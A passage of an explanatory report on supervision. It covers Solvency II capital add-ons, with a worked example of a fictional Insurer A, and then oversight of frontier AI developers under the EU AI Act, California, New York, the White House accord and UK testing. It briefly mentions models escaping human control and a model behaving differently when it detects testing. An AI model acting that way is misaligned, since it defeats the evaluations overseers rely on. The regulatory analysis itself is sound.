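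Insurer A replies that the formula also overstates its market risk. It holds unusually safe investments and thinks its market module should be €100 million, not €110 million. That change would reduce the modified SCR to about €217 million and the excess to below 9%, so the supervisor would no longer have to presume that the deviation was significant.

The supervisor may accept such an offset only if the insurer meets three conditions:

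- A sound method and good data exist to measure how much the overstated risk lowers the modified SCR.
- It would be inappropriate to deal with the overstatement in the usual ways, by replacing standard parameters with the insurer's own or by using an internal model.
- The SCR after the offset still meets the one-in-200 standard.

Insurer A has owned most of these investments for only three years, which is too short a record to show how they would perform in a severe crisis. The insurer therefore fails the first condition, and the modified SCR stays at €224 million.

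These conditions are a compromise. In the 2009 consultation, CEIOPS first proposed that supervisors look only at risks that the formula understated. Several industry bodies objected that this could push the total above the one-in-200 standard. CEIOPS changed its advice to allow offsetting but left it to the insurer to argue for it. The CRO Forum wanted supervisors to take the lead in identifying overstated risks, but CEIOPS refused.

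The industry was right that counting only understated risks would give a biased total. But CEIOPS was also right that insurers should identify the risks that the formula overstates, because they know their business best and have a strong incentive to look. The result is still lopsided because the formula probably overstates some risk at nearly every insurer, but a small company may not be able to afford the analysis to prove it.

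### The decision and its review

The supervisor sends Insurer A a written decision to add €24 million. The decision must state the reasons, the amount, the method of calculation and the start date, and, where relevant, a deadline for fixing the problems and a schedule of progress reports. It must be detailed enough for the insurer to understand what would lead the supervisor to remove the add-on. An insurer that disagrees can challenge the decision under national law. In 2009 some insurers asked for a special appeal process, but CEIOPS thought it inconsistent to create one for add-ons and not for other supervisory measures.

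From the start date, €224 million is Insurer A's SCR for all purposes. If its own funds fell to €220 million, it would be in breach and would have to send the supervisor a recovery plan, even though that amount would have comfortably met the old requirement. The new SCR is also used to calculate the risk margin, the part of technical provisions that allows for uncertainty. The margin rises a little, which reduces own funds, so the true ratio would be slightly below 129%.

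Insurers must also disclose the add-on separately in their public annual solvency reports, with a concise account of the supervisor's justification. Insurer A told its supervisor in confidence that the formula understated its flood risk, and its customers and competitors will now learn this from the add-on. The ORSA report itself stays secret, but that may not reassure an insurer deciding how candid to be next year.

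The supervisor must review the add-on at least once a year, and whenever the circumstances behind it change materially. It can then keep, change or remove the add-on. Under grounds (b) and (c), the supervisor must also ensure that the insurer makes every effort to remedy the deficiencies. Ground (a) has no such duty, because an insurer may cover many homes along one river as long as it has the capital. Insurer A can get the add-on removed by insuring fewer such homes, buying more reinsurance or building a model, or it can keep holding the €24 million.

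### The governance add-on

Insurer A repaired its governance within six months, so ground (c) is no longer available. If it had instead told the supervisor, two months after the inspection, that correcting the addresses would have to wait a year and a half for a new policy system, the supervisor could have concluded that its orders were unlikely to work in time. To use ground (c), the supervisor would also have had to show that the faults were significant and prevented Insurer A from measuring and managing its risks properly.

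To judge whether a governance deviation is significant, the supervisor weighs factors listed in the Delegated Regulation:

- how the fault affects sound management, and whether the insurer carried out a requirement badly or not at all
- how likely and how severe harm to policyholders would be
- the different ways of organising effective governance that suit a company of this size and complexity
- the probable financial loss
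- how long the fault will last.

The supervisor sets the amount using the same factors, where appropriate, along with earlier add-ons for comparable faults at similar insurers. It calculates no modified SCR and applies no threshold. One supervisor might estimate that the misplaced homes could cost Insurer A €12 million more than its model shows, and set an add-on of €12 million. Another might start from a €6 million add-on given to a similar insurer. Either would be hard to prove wrong, because the law requires only that the amount be proportionate to the material risks. Insurer A would also struggle to challenge the comparison, because professional secrecy limits what the supervisor can reveal about the other insurer.

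A formula would probably not help much, because nobody can say how much capital corresponds to a governance failing such as a director not reading the board papers. Two Baltic insurers, AAS Balta and Lietuvos draudimas, accepted this in 2009. In identical comments, they said that CEIOPS "should not be bullied into providing detailed methodologies" for add-ons in general, and should compare add-ons across Europe instead.

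The six-month limit was more controversial. The insurers' federation CEA, now Insurance Europe, argued against any maximum because the time needed depends on the company. CEIOPS answered that how long the insurer needs "is irrelevant" and that what matters is how soon the risk could turn into a loss. This is a good answer, since a flood could happen before Insurer A's new policy system is ready. Extra capital could pay claims while the company corrects the addresses in its records.

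A governance add-on does not count towards the risk margin, unlike the add-on for Insurer A's flood risk. The risk margin reflects what another insurer would charge to take over the policies, and that insurer would presumably take on the flood risk of the riverside homes but not Insurer A's governance problems.

### Changes from January 2027

The revised Directive keeps the four grounds and the rule that the ORSA does not set a capital requirement. According to the text on EUR-Lex, it adds a fifth ground for insurers that use certain transitional measures and would fall short of their SCR without them. Such an insurer must submit an initial phasing-in plan, which sets out how it will meet the SCR by the end of the transitional period, and then an annual report. If it fails to submit either, the supervisor may set an add-on proportionate to the material risks from this failure, without first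 finding a deviation in the insurer's risk profile.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) replaces only one paragraph in the chapter on add-ons, the one about the special valuation rules in ground (d). The thresholds, the subtraction, the limits on offsetting and the governance factors stay the same. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 18 February 2026 as Regulation 2026/269, according to Europalov's *Forsikringsdirektivet*, a Norwegian page that tracks EU law.

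The same amendment could also affect Insurer A because it updates the standard formula's natural catastrophe parameters to reflect climate science and recent disasters. The revised Directive requires EIOPA to keep reviewing these parameters so that they stay in line with insurers' actual exposure. Suppose the new parameters raise Insurer A's underwriting module from €120 million to €130 million. Its SCR before any add-on would be €208 million, while the capital needed to cover its actual risk would still be €224 million. The difference would shrink to €16 million, or about 8%, and the supervisor would have to decide without a threshold whether that is still significant.

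## How often add-ons are used and whether the review works

Insurer A is one of the few insurers with an add-on. At the end of 2018, 21 of the 2,819 insurers and reinsurers under Solvency II had one, according to EIOPA's *Report on the use of capital add-ons during 2018* (2019). That could mean that the standard formula suits almost every insurer, that supervisors solve most problems in other ways, or that they avoid a tool they ought to use.

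### The count since 2016

The UK's supervisor set most of the early add-ons, so the totals changed a lot once the data no longer included the UK. The table separates British add-ons from the rest. Figures for the first two years come from EIOPA's *Report on the use of capital add-ons during 2017* (2018), and the others come from EIOPA's later figures.

| End of year | All add-ons | UK | Other countries |
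|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 2017 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 2019 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| 2020 | 9 | Not included | 9 |

When EIOPA (2021) published the figure for 2020, it described the number of add-ons as decreasing, but outside the UK the number had fallen by only one. Use in those countries nearly doubled in the second year of Solvency II and then stayed flat, while British use fell by two-fifths before the UK left the EU.

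EIOPA now publishes the numbers as a dashboard and a spreadsheet, and its statistics page lists data for 2017 to 2024. The dashboard leaves the UK out of the earlier years too, so its totals for those years are lower than in the original reports.

A year-end count can also miss add-ons that last only a few months. Two supervisors used add-ons for the first time in 2017, to deal with weak governance, and removed them before the year ended.

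### Sizes and grounds

Add-ons hardly affect the market as a whole. They made up about 1% of the total SCR of insurers using the standard formula in 2017 and 2018, and less than 0.1% in 2020. But they can be large for the few insurers that have one. In 2017, they ranged from 1% to 83% of the insurer's SCR, with an average of 30%. EIOPA (2021) reported averages of 32% for 2018 and 38% for 2019. The average for 2020 was 25% without the UK. Large insurers dominate these averages because EIOPA divides the sum of the add-ons by the sum of the SCRs. One add-on in 2017 exceeded €1 billion, while most were below €100 million.

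These percentages understate how much an add-on raises the requirement, because they are calculated on an SCR that already includes the add-on. An add-on that makes up 30% of the final SCR has raised the original figure by 43%. If it makes up 83%, the final SCR is almost six times the original. Insurer A's €24 million add-on is about 11% of its new SCR, so it is one of the smaller ones.

The largest add-ons went to specialised companies whose main risks the standard formula does not capture, such as war and liability for medicines. The Norwegian Shipowners' Mutual War Risks Insurance Association had an SCR of $386 million in 2020, of which $270 million was an add-on for war, piracy and terrorism, according to a Japanese research institute's summary of EIOPA's report (中村 [Nakamura], 2021, *EIOPAによる資本アドオンの使用に関する2020年報告書の公表*). Without it, the association would have needed only $116 million,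 even though a single war could damage many of its members' ships at once.

Most add-ons correct the standard formula, as Insurer A's does:

| Ground | 2017 | 2018 | 2019, without the UK | 2020, without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 19 | 18 | 7 | 7 |
| Internal model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Special valuation rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

EIOPA expected few add-ons for internal models, because a supervisor that approves a model has already accepted that it reflects the insurer's material risks. The low number for governance is more surprising, because supervisors find many faults in boards, controls and ORSAs. They evidently prefer to order insurers to fix these faults rather than impose an add-on. One of the 2018 governance add-ons went to an insurer that had too little control over a foreign branch's expenses.

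Add-ons also tend to last. Of the 20 in force at the end of 2016, 18 were still in force a year later. EIOPA took this as a sign that an add-on can be a good solution where an internal model would be unsuitable. That is plausible for a war insurer, whose risks will continue to differ from the formula's assumptions. But EIOPA also calls add-ons "transitory", and for these companies they look more like a permanent part of the capital requirement.

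### Why there are so few

Some national supervisors told EIOPA that the law discourages add-ons by making them a last resort. That is probably true, but it cannot explain why some countries use add-ons more than others, since the UK applied the same Directive until it left the EU. EIOPA's figures covered 2,816 insurers in 2019, including those in the UK, and 2,447 in 2020 without them, so the UK had roughly 370. On that estimate, about 2.4% of UK insurers had an add-on in 2019, compared with 0.4% elsewhere.

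Part of this gap may come from differences in risk, because London attracts unusual commercial insurance that a formula for typical European companies is likely to fit badly. Yet Germany, one of the largest markets, had no add-ons at the end of any year from 2016 to 2020, even though a number of German insurers had relied on offsetting to call their deviation from the formula insignificant. It is hard to believe that all of them were right. BaFin has used add-ons since then, as in its 2023 decision on a life insurer's IT governance.

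Several supervisors gave EIOPA a different reason, that their insurers already had plenty of capital. EIOPA rejected this. An add-on corrects the capital requirement, which can be wrong however much capital the insurer holds. If Insurer A's supervisor had left the SCR alone because own funds of €290 million seemed enough, the company would still be publishing a solvency ratio of 145%, when 129% is closer to the truth. Delay could also make the correction more damaging. If own funds fell to €210 million, adding the same €24 million to the SCR would put Insurer A in breach, and it would have to find new capital when it was already weak.

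#### Settlements without a decision

Supervisors may rarely need a formal add-on because insurers agree to hold more capital first. EIOPA reported that early dialogue had led some companies to hold a prudent margin. It also found five "self-imposed" add-ons in 2017 and three in 2018, but left them all out of its totals. Some of these insurers chose to hold more capital than the formula required. Others had agreed with their supervisor to hold a specific extra amount, after the supervisor decided that the formal procedure was too difficult.

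Such an agreement binds an insurer less than a formal add-on does. Suppose Insurer A had promised to behave as if its SCR were €224 million, and its own funds then fell to €215 million. Under a formal add-on, it would be in breach and would owe the supervisor a recovery plan. Under the promise, its legal ratio would be 107.5%, so it would not be in breach. Customers would not learn of the promise from the published SCR either. EIOPA therefore wants supervisors to stop making these arrangements. In its report on 2017, it still welcomed voluntary extra caution by insurers and objected only to calling it an add-on. A year later, it said that insurers should avoid this practice too, and record the extra capital under overall solvency needs in the ORSA.

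In 2018, three supervisors considered an add-on and then dropped the idea. In one case, the deviation from the formula turned out to be insignificant. In another, the insurer faced a huge potential tax claim, but the problem went away before the supervisor had decided. These were good reasons not to act, and the cases show that some supervisors seriously consider add-ons that never appear in the statistics. Few such cases are known, but the threat of an add-on could influence insurers much more than EIOPA's figures show. For example, the figures don't record when an insurer buys more reinsurance after a difficult meeting with its supervisor.

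#### Reluctance

In its report on 2017, EIOPA suspected that add-ons had a "negative image" and that supervisors disliked how much judgement they required. It also mentioned scarce staff, long procedures, difficult calculations and a lack of experience. In the next survey, supervisors complained about the huge amount of data they needed to justify an add-on and the risk of a long court case.

Some supervisors also admitted that they should have set add-ons to protect policyholders but had not, because the process was too complex. This is the most convincing evidence in the surveys, since supervisors have little reason to invent their own failures. EIOPA did not publish the number of such cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total number of add-ons should have been 25 or 250.

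Formal policies for setting add-ons do not seem to lead supervisors to use them more. Only two of the six supervisors that set add-ons in 2017 had such a policy. By 2020, eight supervisors had formalised their process, but only three of them had an add-on in force. Most supervisors without a policy thought the law or their handbooks already gave them enough guidance.

Add-ons are probably rare because of both supervisors' reluctance and the law's wording. A supervisor that expects an add-on to take months of work and perhaps lead to a lawsuit can cite the words "last resort" and choose an easier measure, and it is difficult to prove that choice wrong. The private agreements also fit this explanation, because the supervisor and the insurer both accepted that more capital was necessary, but the supervisor still avoided imposing an add-on.

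Publicity may make this worse or better. Until the end of 2020, countries could let insurers leave add-ons out of their public reports. EIOPA hoped that disclosure would improve risk management, and praised two insurers that had voluntarily published the amount of their add-ons and the reasons for them. But an insurer has more reason to fight an add-on that will be made public. According to Nakamura, seven of the nine insurers with an add-on in 2020 disclosed it, one did not, and one published no report because it was in liquidation.

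### The British reform

The UK has since tried to make add-ons easier to use. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, introduced new rules from 31 December 2024. The PRA's 2024 statement of policy on add-ons describes the aim as a "more practical and effective supervisory tool". It keeps the 10% and 15% thresholds but does not call add-ons a last resort.

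The biggest change is that the PRA can now approve an internal model with a small, temporary weakness and cover that weakness with a "residual model limitation" add-on. Under the old rules, it had to reject a new model, or a major change to one, that did not fully comply with the requirements.

Suppose Insurer A were British and had applied to use its own flood model. The model gives an SCR of €216 million, but the company has little claims data for one stretch of the river, and the PRA calculates that a sound estimate would be €224 million. The PRA could approve the model with an add-on of €8 million, less than 4% of the SCR, and remove the add-on when Insurer A had collected enough data. The PRA expects an insurer's residual add-ons to total less than 10% of its SCR, so it would not use them to approve a model with a serious fault.

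Two other changes reduce the work involved. The PRA can express an add-on as a formula, so that its amount changes as the business does. If Insurer A's add-on were 12% of its SCR before the add-on, and that SCR grew from €200 million to €220 million, the add-on would rise from €24 million to €26.4 million without a new decision. The PRA also no longer promises to review add-ons every year, and decides case by case how often to do so.

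In exceptional circumstances, the PRA can also use a shortcut when it distrusts an internal model. It adds a proportion of the difference between the model's SCR and the standard formula's, based on how strong its doubts are. If the model gave €180 million and the formula €200 million, a moderately worried supervisor might add half the difference, €10 million. This addresses one complaint in EIOPA's surveys because it needs much less data than rebuilding the model, but it worsens another because no calculation can show that the right proportion was a half and not a third.

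#### What insurers objected to

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS2/24* (2024) reports that most insurers supported simpler model rules, and some liked the prospect of faster approvals. Others feared that the PRA would use add-ons to raise capital requirements generally. The PRA replied that it did not intend this, and that residual add-ons would be small.

Two respondents wanted the PRA to use its new safeguards only exceptionally, and one of them asked how often it expected to use them. The PRA refused to give a figure because the answer depends on the models insurers submit. Another respondent thought the definition of a model limitation was wide enough to cover every assumption in a model. The PRA answered that a limitation counts only if it prevents the model from meeting the legal standards. An insurer that does not want an add-on can withdraw its application and improve the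 model first.

One respondent argued that the old regime had protected policyholders well enough. The PRA agreed, but thought the regime had cost insurers and the PRA itself more than it should. Its case for the reform is therefore more about reducing the cost of supervision than about making insurers safer.

The PRA dropped its proposals to require insurers to disclose residual add-ons and to include them in its own regular summary of add-ons. The summary will cover only add-ons for significant deviations. This reduces the stigma that EIOPA worried about, but it also prevents the public from counting the add-ons that the reform was most likely to increase.

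The reform makes an add-on more attractive to some insurers, because accepting one can now get them an approval they want. It makes less difference to a company like Insurer A, which uses the standard formula and would rather have no add-on. The supervisor still has to calculate that company's add-on and defend the calculation.

### What supervisors measure

Even a perfectly calculated add-on shows only that the supervisor corrected the insurer's capital requirement. EIOPA's figures compare add-ons with SCRs, and do not show whether the companies then raised capital, reduced their risks or simply accepted a smaller surplus. Insurer A could respond in any of these ways. One of the nine insurers with an add-on in 2020 was Irish and was in liquidation from 2020 to 2022, so an add-on does not guarantee survival. But the case doesn't show that add-ons are useless, because the extra capital may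 have left more money for policyholders.

Supervisors mostly publish counts of their own activity for the wider review. Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, carried out 111 on-site inspections from 2020 to 2023 with a staff of 58 or 59, according to its *Template C for the disclosure of quantitative aggregate statistical data*. Only two of the inspections were unplanned. In 2024, EIOPA made 12 country visits, took part in 41 supervisory colleges and coordinated seven platforms on which national supervisors work together (EIOPA, 2025). Its report on 2025 describes similar work (EIOPA, 2026).

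These numbers help check whether a supervisor is doing its job, but it is hard to tell from them whether its work is effective. Two unplanned inspections in four years could mean that Austrian insurers caused few surprises, or that the supervisor's staff had no time to follow them up. If inspections doubled next year, the reason could be stricter supervision or worse insurers.

Cases in which a supervisor went back to check are better evidence. The Central Bank of Ireland rechecked the two PartnerRe companies and was satisfied with their improvements. The two supervisors that set governance add-ons in 2017 removed them within the year, presumably because the insurers had fixed the faults. Supervisors therefore seem able to get insurers to change their controls and documents. But the supervisor that orders the changes also decides when they are good enough, and the published cases are too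 few and too unusual to represent the rest.

It is harder to tell whether better controls lead to fewer failures. Few insurers stay below their SCR for long, but this is weak evidence that the review works, because failures should be rare even if nobody reads the insurers' reports. If all 2,819 insurers in 2018 had held exactly their SCR, and the requirement had been accurate, about 14 would have lost all their own funds in an average year, and most insurers hold more than their SCR.

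### Isolating the effect of the ORSA

It is even harder to tell how much of any improvement comes from the ORSA. Solvency II introduced the ORSA, the new capital requirements and the new reporting rules together on 1 January 2016. Every insurer had to do an ORSA, so there was no comparison group. A fall in insurer failures after that date could be due to any part of the package, or to strong financial markets.

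Comparing closely supervised insurers with the rest would be misleading, because supervisors focus on the companies they worry about. Suppose risky insurers have a 4% chance of failing within five years, and intensive supervision cuts it to 2%. Safe insurers, which the supervisor mostly leaves alone, have a 0.5% chance. The closely supervised insurers would then fail four times as often as the others, even though supervision had halved their risk.

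Insurers also fail too rarely for a change in the failure rate to be detected quickly. Suppose five insurers fail in an average year, and a better review would reduce this to two or three. Even without the better review, about one year in eight would have two or fewer failures by chance. Ten years of data would make a halving much easier to see, but interest rates, the law and the insurers themselves would all have changed in that time.

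The rules that apply from January 2027 may offer a better comparison. A non-life insurer with €95 million in annual premiums, just under the limit for the two-year ORSA cycle, is probably much like one with €105 million, except that the larger one must do the assessment every year. If insurers just below and just above the limit made equally accurate forecasts after several years, and supervisors found equally serious faults in both groups, the extra ORSAs would be hard to justify for companies of that size. Supervisors can still require annual ORSAs from the small insurers that worry them, which would make the comparison less reliable. It would also measure only the value of doing an ORSA more often, not of doing one at all.

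Britain's PRA stopped requiring the regular supervisory report from the end of 2023, so its staff have one fewer document to compare with an insurer's ORSA. If they still find the same kinds of problem, EU supervisors might also be able to do without the report, although the British and EU systems now differ in many other ways.

Supervisors could learn more from their own files if they noted which source first revealed each weakness and what the insurer did about it. At Insurer A, they would credit the ORSA reports with revealing the missing €10 million and the floor that the directors had overlooked, and the inspection with revealing the 600 homes recorded at the wrong addresses, though the inspectors went there only because the ORSA was poor.

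## What AI regulators receive from developers and what they can do with it

Insurer A's supervisor could demand data, inspect offices and raise a capital requirement because the law gave it those powers. AI regulators work under much newer laws, which differ a lot from place to place. The EU has the most detailed system. California and New York have narrower statutes, the White House has voluntary commitments, and the British government tests AI models without a law to enforce.

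All of them deal with developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments worry that the models might help someone build a biological weapon, or might themselves carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. A developer self-assessment is the company's own account of these risks and its safeguards.

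### What developers send to the EU

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

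Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that stay outside still have to obey the Act. They can also expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

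Under the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a signatory prepares two main documents. The first is a company-wide framework in which the developer defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. It reassesses the framework at least every 12 months, and that assessment must cover any occasions when the company did not follow its own rules.

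The second document, the model report, usually covers a single model. In it, the developer argues in detail that the model's risks are acceptable, including its margin of safety, and describes the tests and safeguards that support this argument. The developer must also state the safeguards' limitations and outline how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. It attaches any available reports from outside testers, or explains why it did not use outside testers.

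A developer updates the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month. It must update the report sooner if something materially undermines the report's case, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable.

Signatories also report serious incidents. The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

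- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

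On paper, the AI Office therefore hears from developers more often than most insurance supervisors receive an ORSA report. But developers set most of the standards by which they judge themselves. The code requires state-of-the-art tests, a safety margin and at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer decides where each tier begins, and could set the tiers so far apart that several generations of models stay in the same one. The AI Office would see this in the developer's framework, but it has no official set of tiers to compare it with.

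*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups make a similar complaint. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

### Release without approval

A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model and only has to submit the model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the argument that the risks are acceptable, but the AI Office might not receive the details of the tests and safeguards until three weeks after customers start using the model.

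The AI Office may read the report closely, send questions or do nothing. The Act's articles on information requests, evaluations and corrective measures allow the Commission to act but do not require it to review each report or reply. Article 36 of the Solvency II Directive, by contrast, requires insurance supervisors to review insurers. A developer that hears nothing cannot tell whether the AI Office found its argument convincing or has not yet read it.

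The AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and discusses it with them in "technical compliance dialogues", its "first tool of choice" according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which met on 17 July 2026 to discuss how to carry out specific safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

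### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had formal powers over these developers. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change that date. It did delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

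Under Article 91 of the Act (European Commission online text), the Commission's mildest power is to request the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

Article 92, in the European Commission's online text, lets the AI Office test the model itself if the answers are not enough. The Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

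*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access for these tests to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test. The regulation has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An insurance supervisor can only rerun a flood scenario, whereas the AI Office can test the actual model in the situation that concerns it, although a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

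The strongest powers are in Article 93, in the European Commission's online text. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level
- restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

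These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows this if the Commission makes an initial finding that a developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because the articles of the Act on which the regulation is based mention detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings, but not interim measures.

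The AI Office's power over market access is comparable to an insurance supervisor's power to withdraw a licence, and the law lets it act before a disaster happens. Its powers are weaker when a developer submits a careless risk assessment but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The Commission can then ask more questions, test the model, negotiate or seek a fine for breaking Article 55. It has no clear power to order the company to redo the assessment, because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are in Article 55, which is missing from the first item on the list.

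Read literally, Article 93 also makes it easier for the Commission to demand a model's withdrawal than to demand better safeguards. The Commission must evaluate the model before it can demand safeguards, but it can demand withdrawal just by showing that this is necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect it to try a milder measure first if one would work.

Withdrawal also has practical limits. If a developer has published a model's weights, a recall cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. Taking a model off the EU market also does not stop a developer in California from using it internally.

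### Fines and staff

The Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 of the AI Act (European Commission's online text) if it finds that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, gave misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

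The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers well. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and thought even fewer independent evaluators were qualified to test them. He cited a report by the campaign group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They said the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, and that it was "nobody's job" to watch developments at the frontier.

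The same experts had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. A team of 100 could assign several people to each of 10 companies, but if there were many more companies, it would have to choose which reports to read thoroughly, much as insurance supervisors do.

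A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. This may become one of its best sources, because an employee can reveal what a company left out of its report.

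### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and make the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule.

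These summaries are the closest Californian equivalent to an ORSA report, because they go to the state in confidence. They also cover models that a company uses internally but has never sold, which an authority concerned mainly with products could easily miss. But the developer sends only a summary, and the law does not require the office to review or answer it. The office does have to review reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must normally send within 15 days.

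If a developer breaks SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that spends billions of dollars training models may hardly notice that amount. The law also gives the state no power to withdraw a model or order better safeguards, so its powers are weaker than an insurance supervisor's.

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53 since its 2026 amendments, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. The department already supervises New York's insurers and receives ORSA reports under the state's own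 rules. The office's staff could learn from colleagues who have read these reports for years, but the act does not give them the same powers over capital and licences.

Federal law could displace both statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so developers have to plan for both statutes unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

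Some members of Congress want a stronger federal regulator. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Its penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so a five-day violation could cost more than California's maximum penalty.

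### The White House accord and British testing

The White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies in September 2026. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Until the standards are set, the auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but will have less basis for judging whether those rules are good enough.

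Because an outside auditor works inside the company, it could find things that a regulator reading a report would miss. The audit's usefulness depends largely on whether the government sees the results and on what happens to an auditor that reports problems to the company paying it. A voluntary accord gives the government no legal power to fine a company that breaks its promises, but the government could respond in other ways, such as buying from a competitor.

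The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release. Because it runs its own tests, the institute depends less on a company's written account than a regulator that receives only a report. But it cannot require reports, impose penalties, or compel a developer to provide access, fix a fault or delay a release.

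The institute's advantage is its staff. The experts who led work on the EU's safety chapter held it up as a model for the AI Office because it had hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by headhunting them, recruiting quickly and paying unusually well for a government body. A regulator with strong powers needs specialists like these to know when to use those powers.

The table compares the five arrangements as of December 2026:

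| | Who reports | What and how often | Must the authority review or answer? | What it can do | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers of models with systemic risk; the details apply to signatories of the code | Framework, reassessed yearly; model report at release and usually every six months; incidents in 2 to 15 days | No duty for each report | Request information, test models, demand measures or withdrawal, fine up to 3% of turnover | Small safety unit, 60 outside experts |
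| California | Developers of the most advanced models; most duties only above $500m revenue | Summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months; incidents normally in 15 days | Only incident reports | Seek up to $1m per violation | Existing state offices |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers | Published framework; incidents in 72 hours | Annual public report by the new office | Seek up to $1m, then $3m | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
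| White House accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | No legal duty | No legal penalties | Companies hire the auditors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody has to | Access to models by agreement | No legal duty | Test and advise | Government-funded specialists |

### The first months of enforcement

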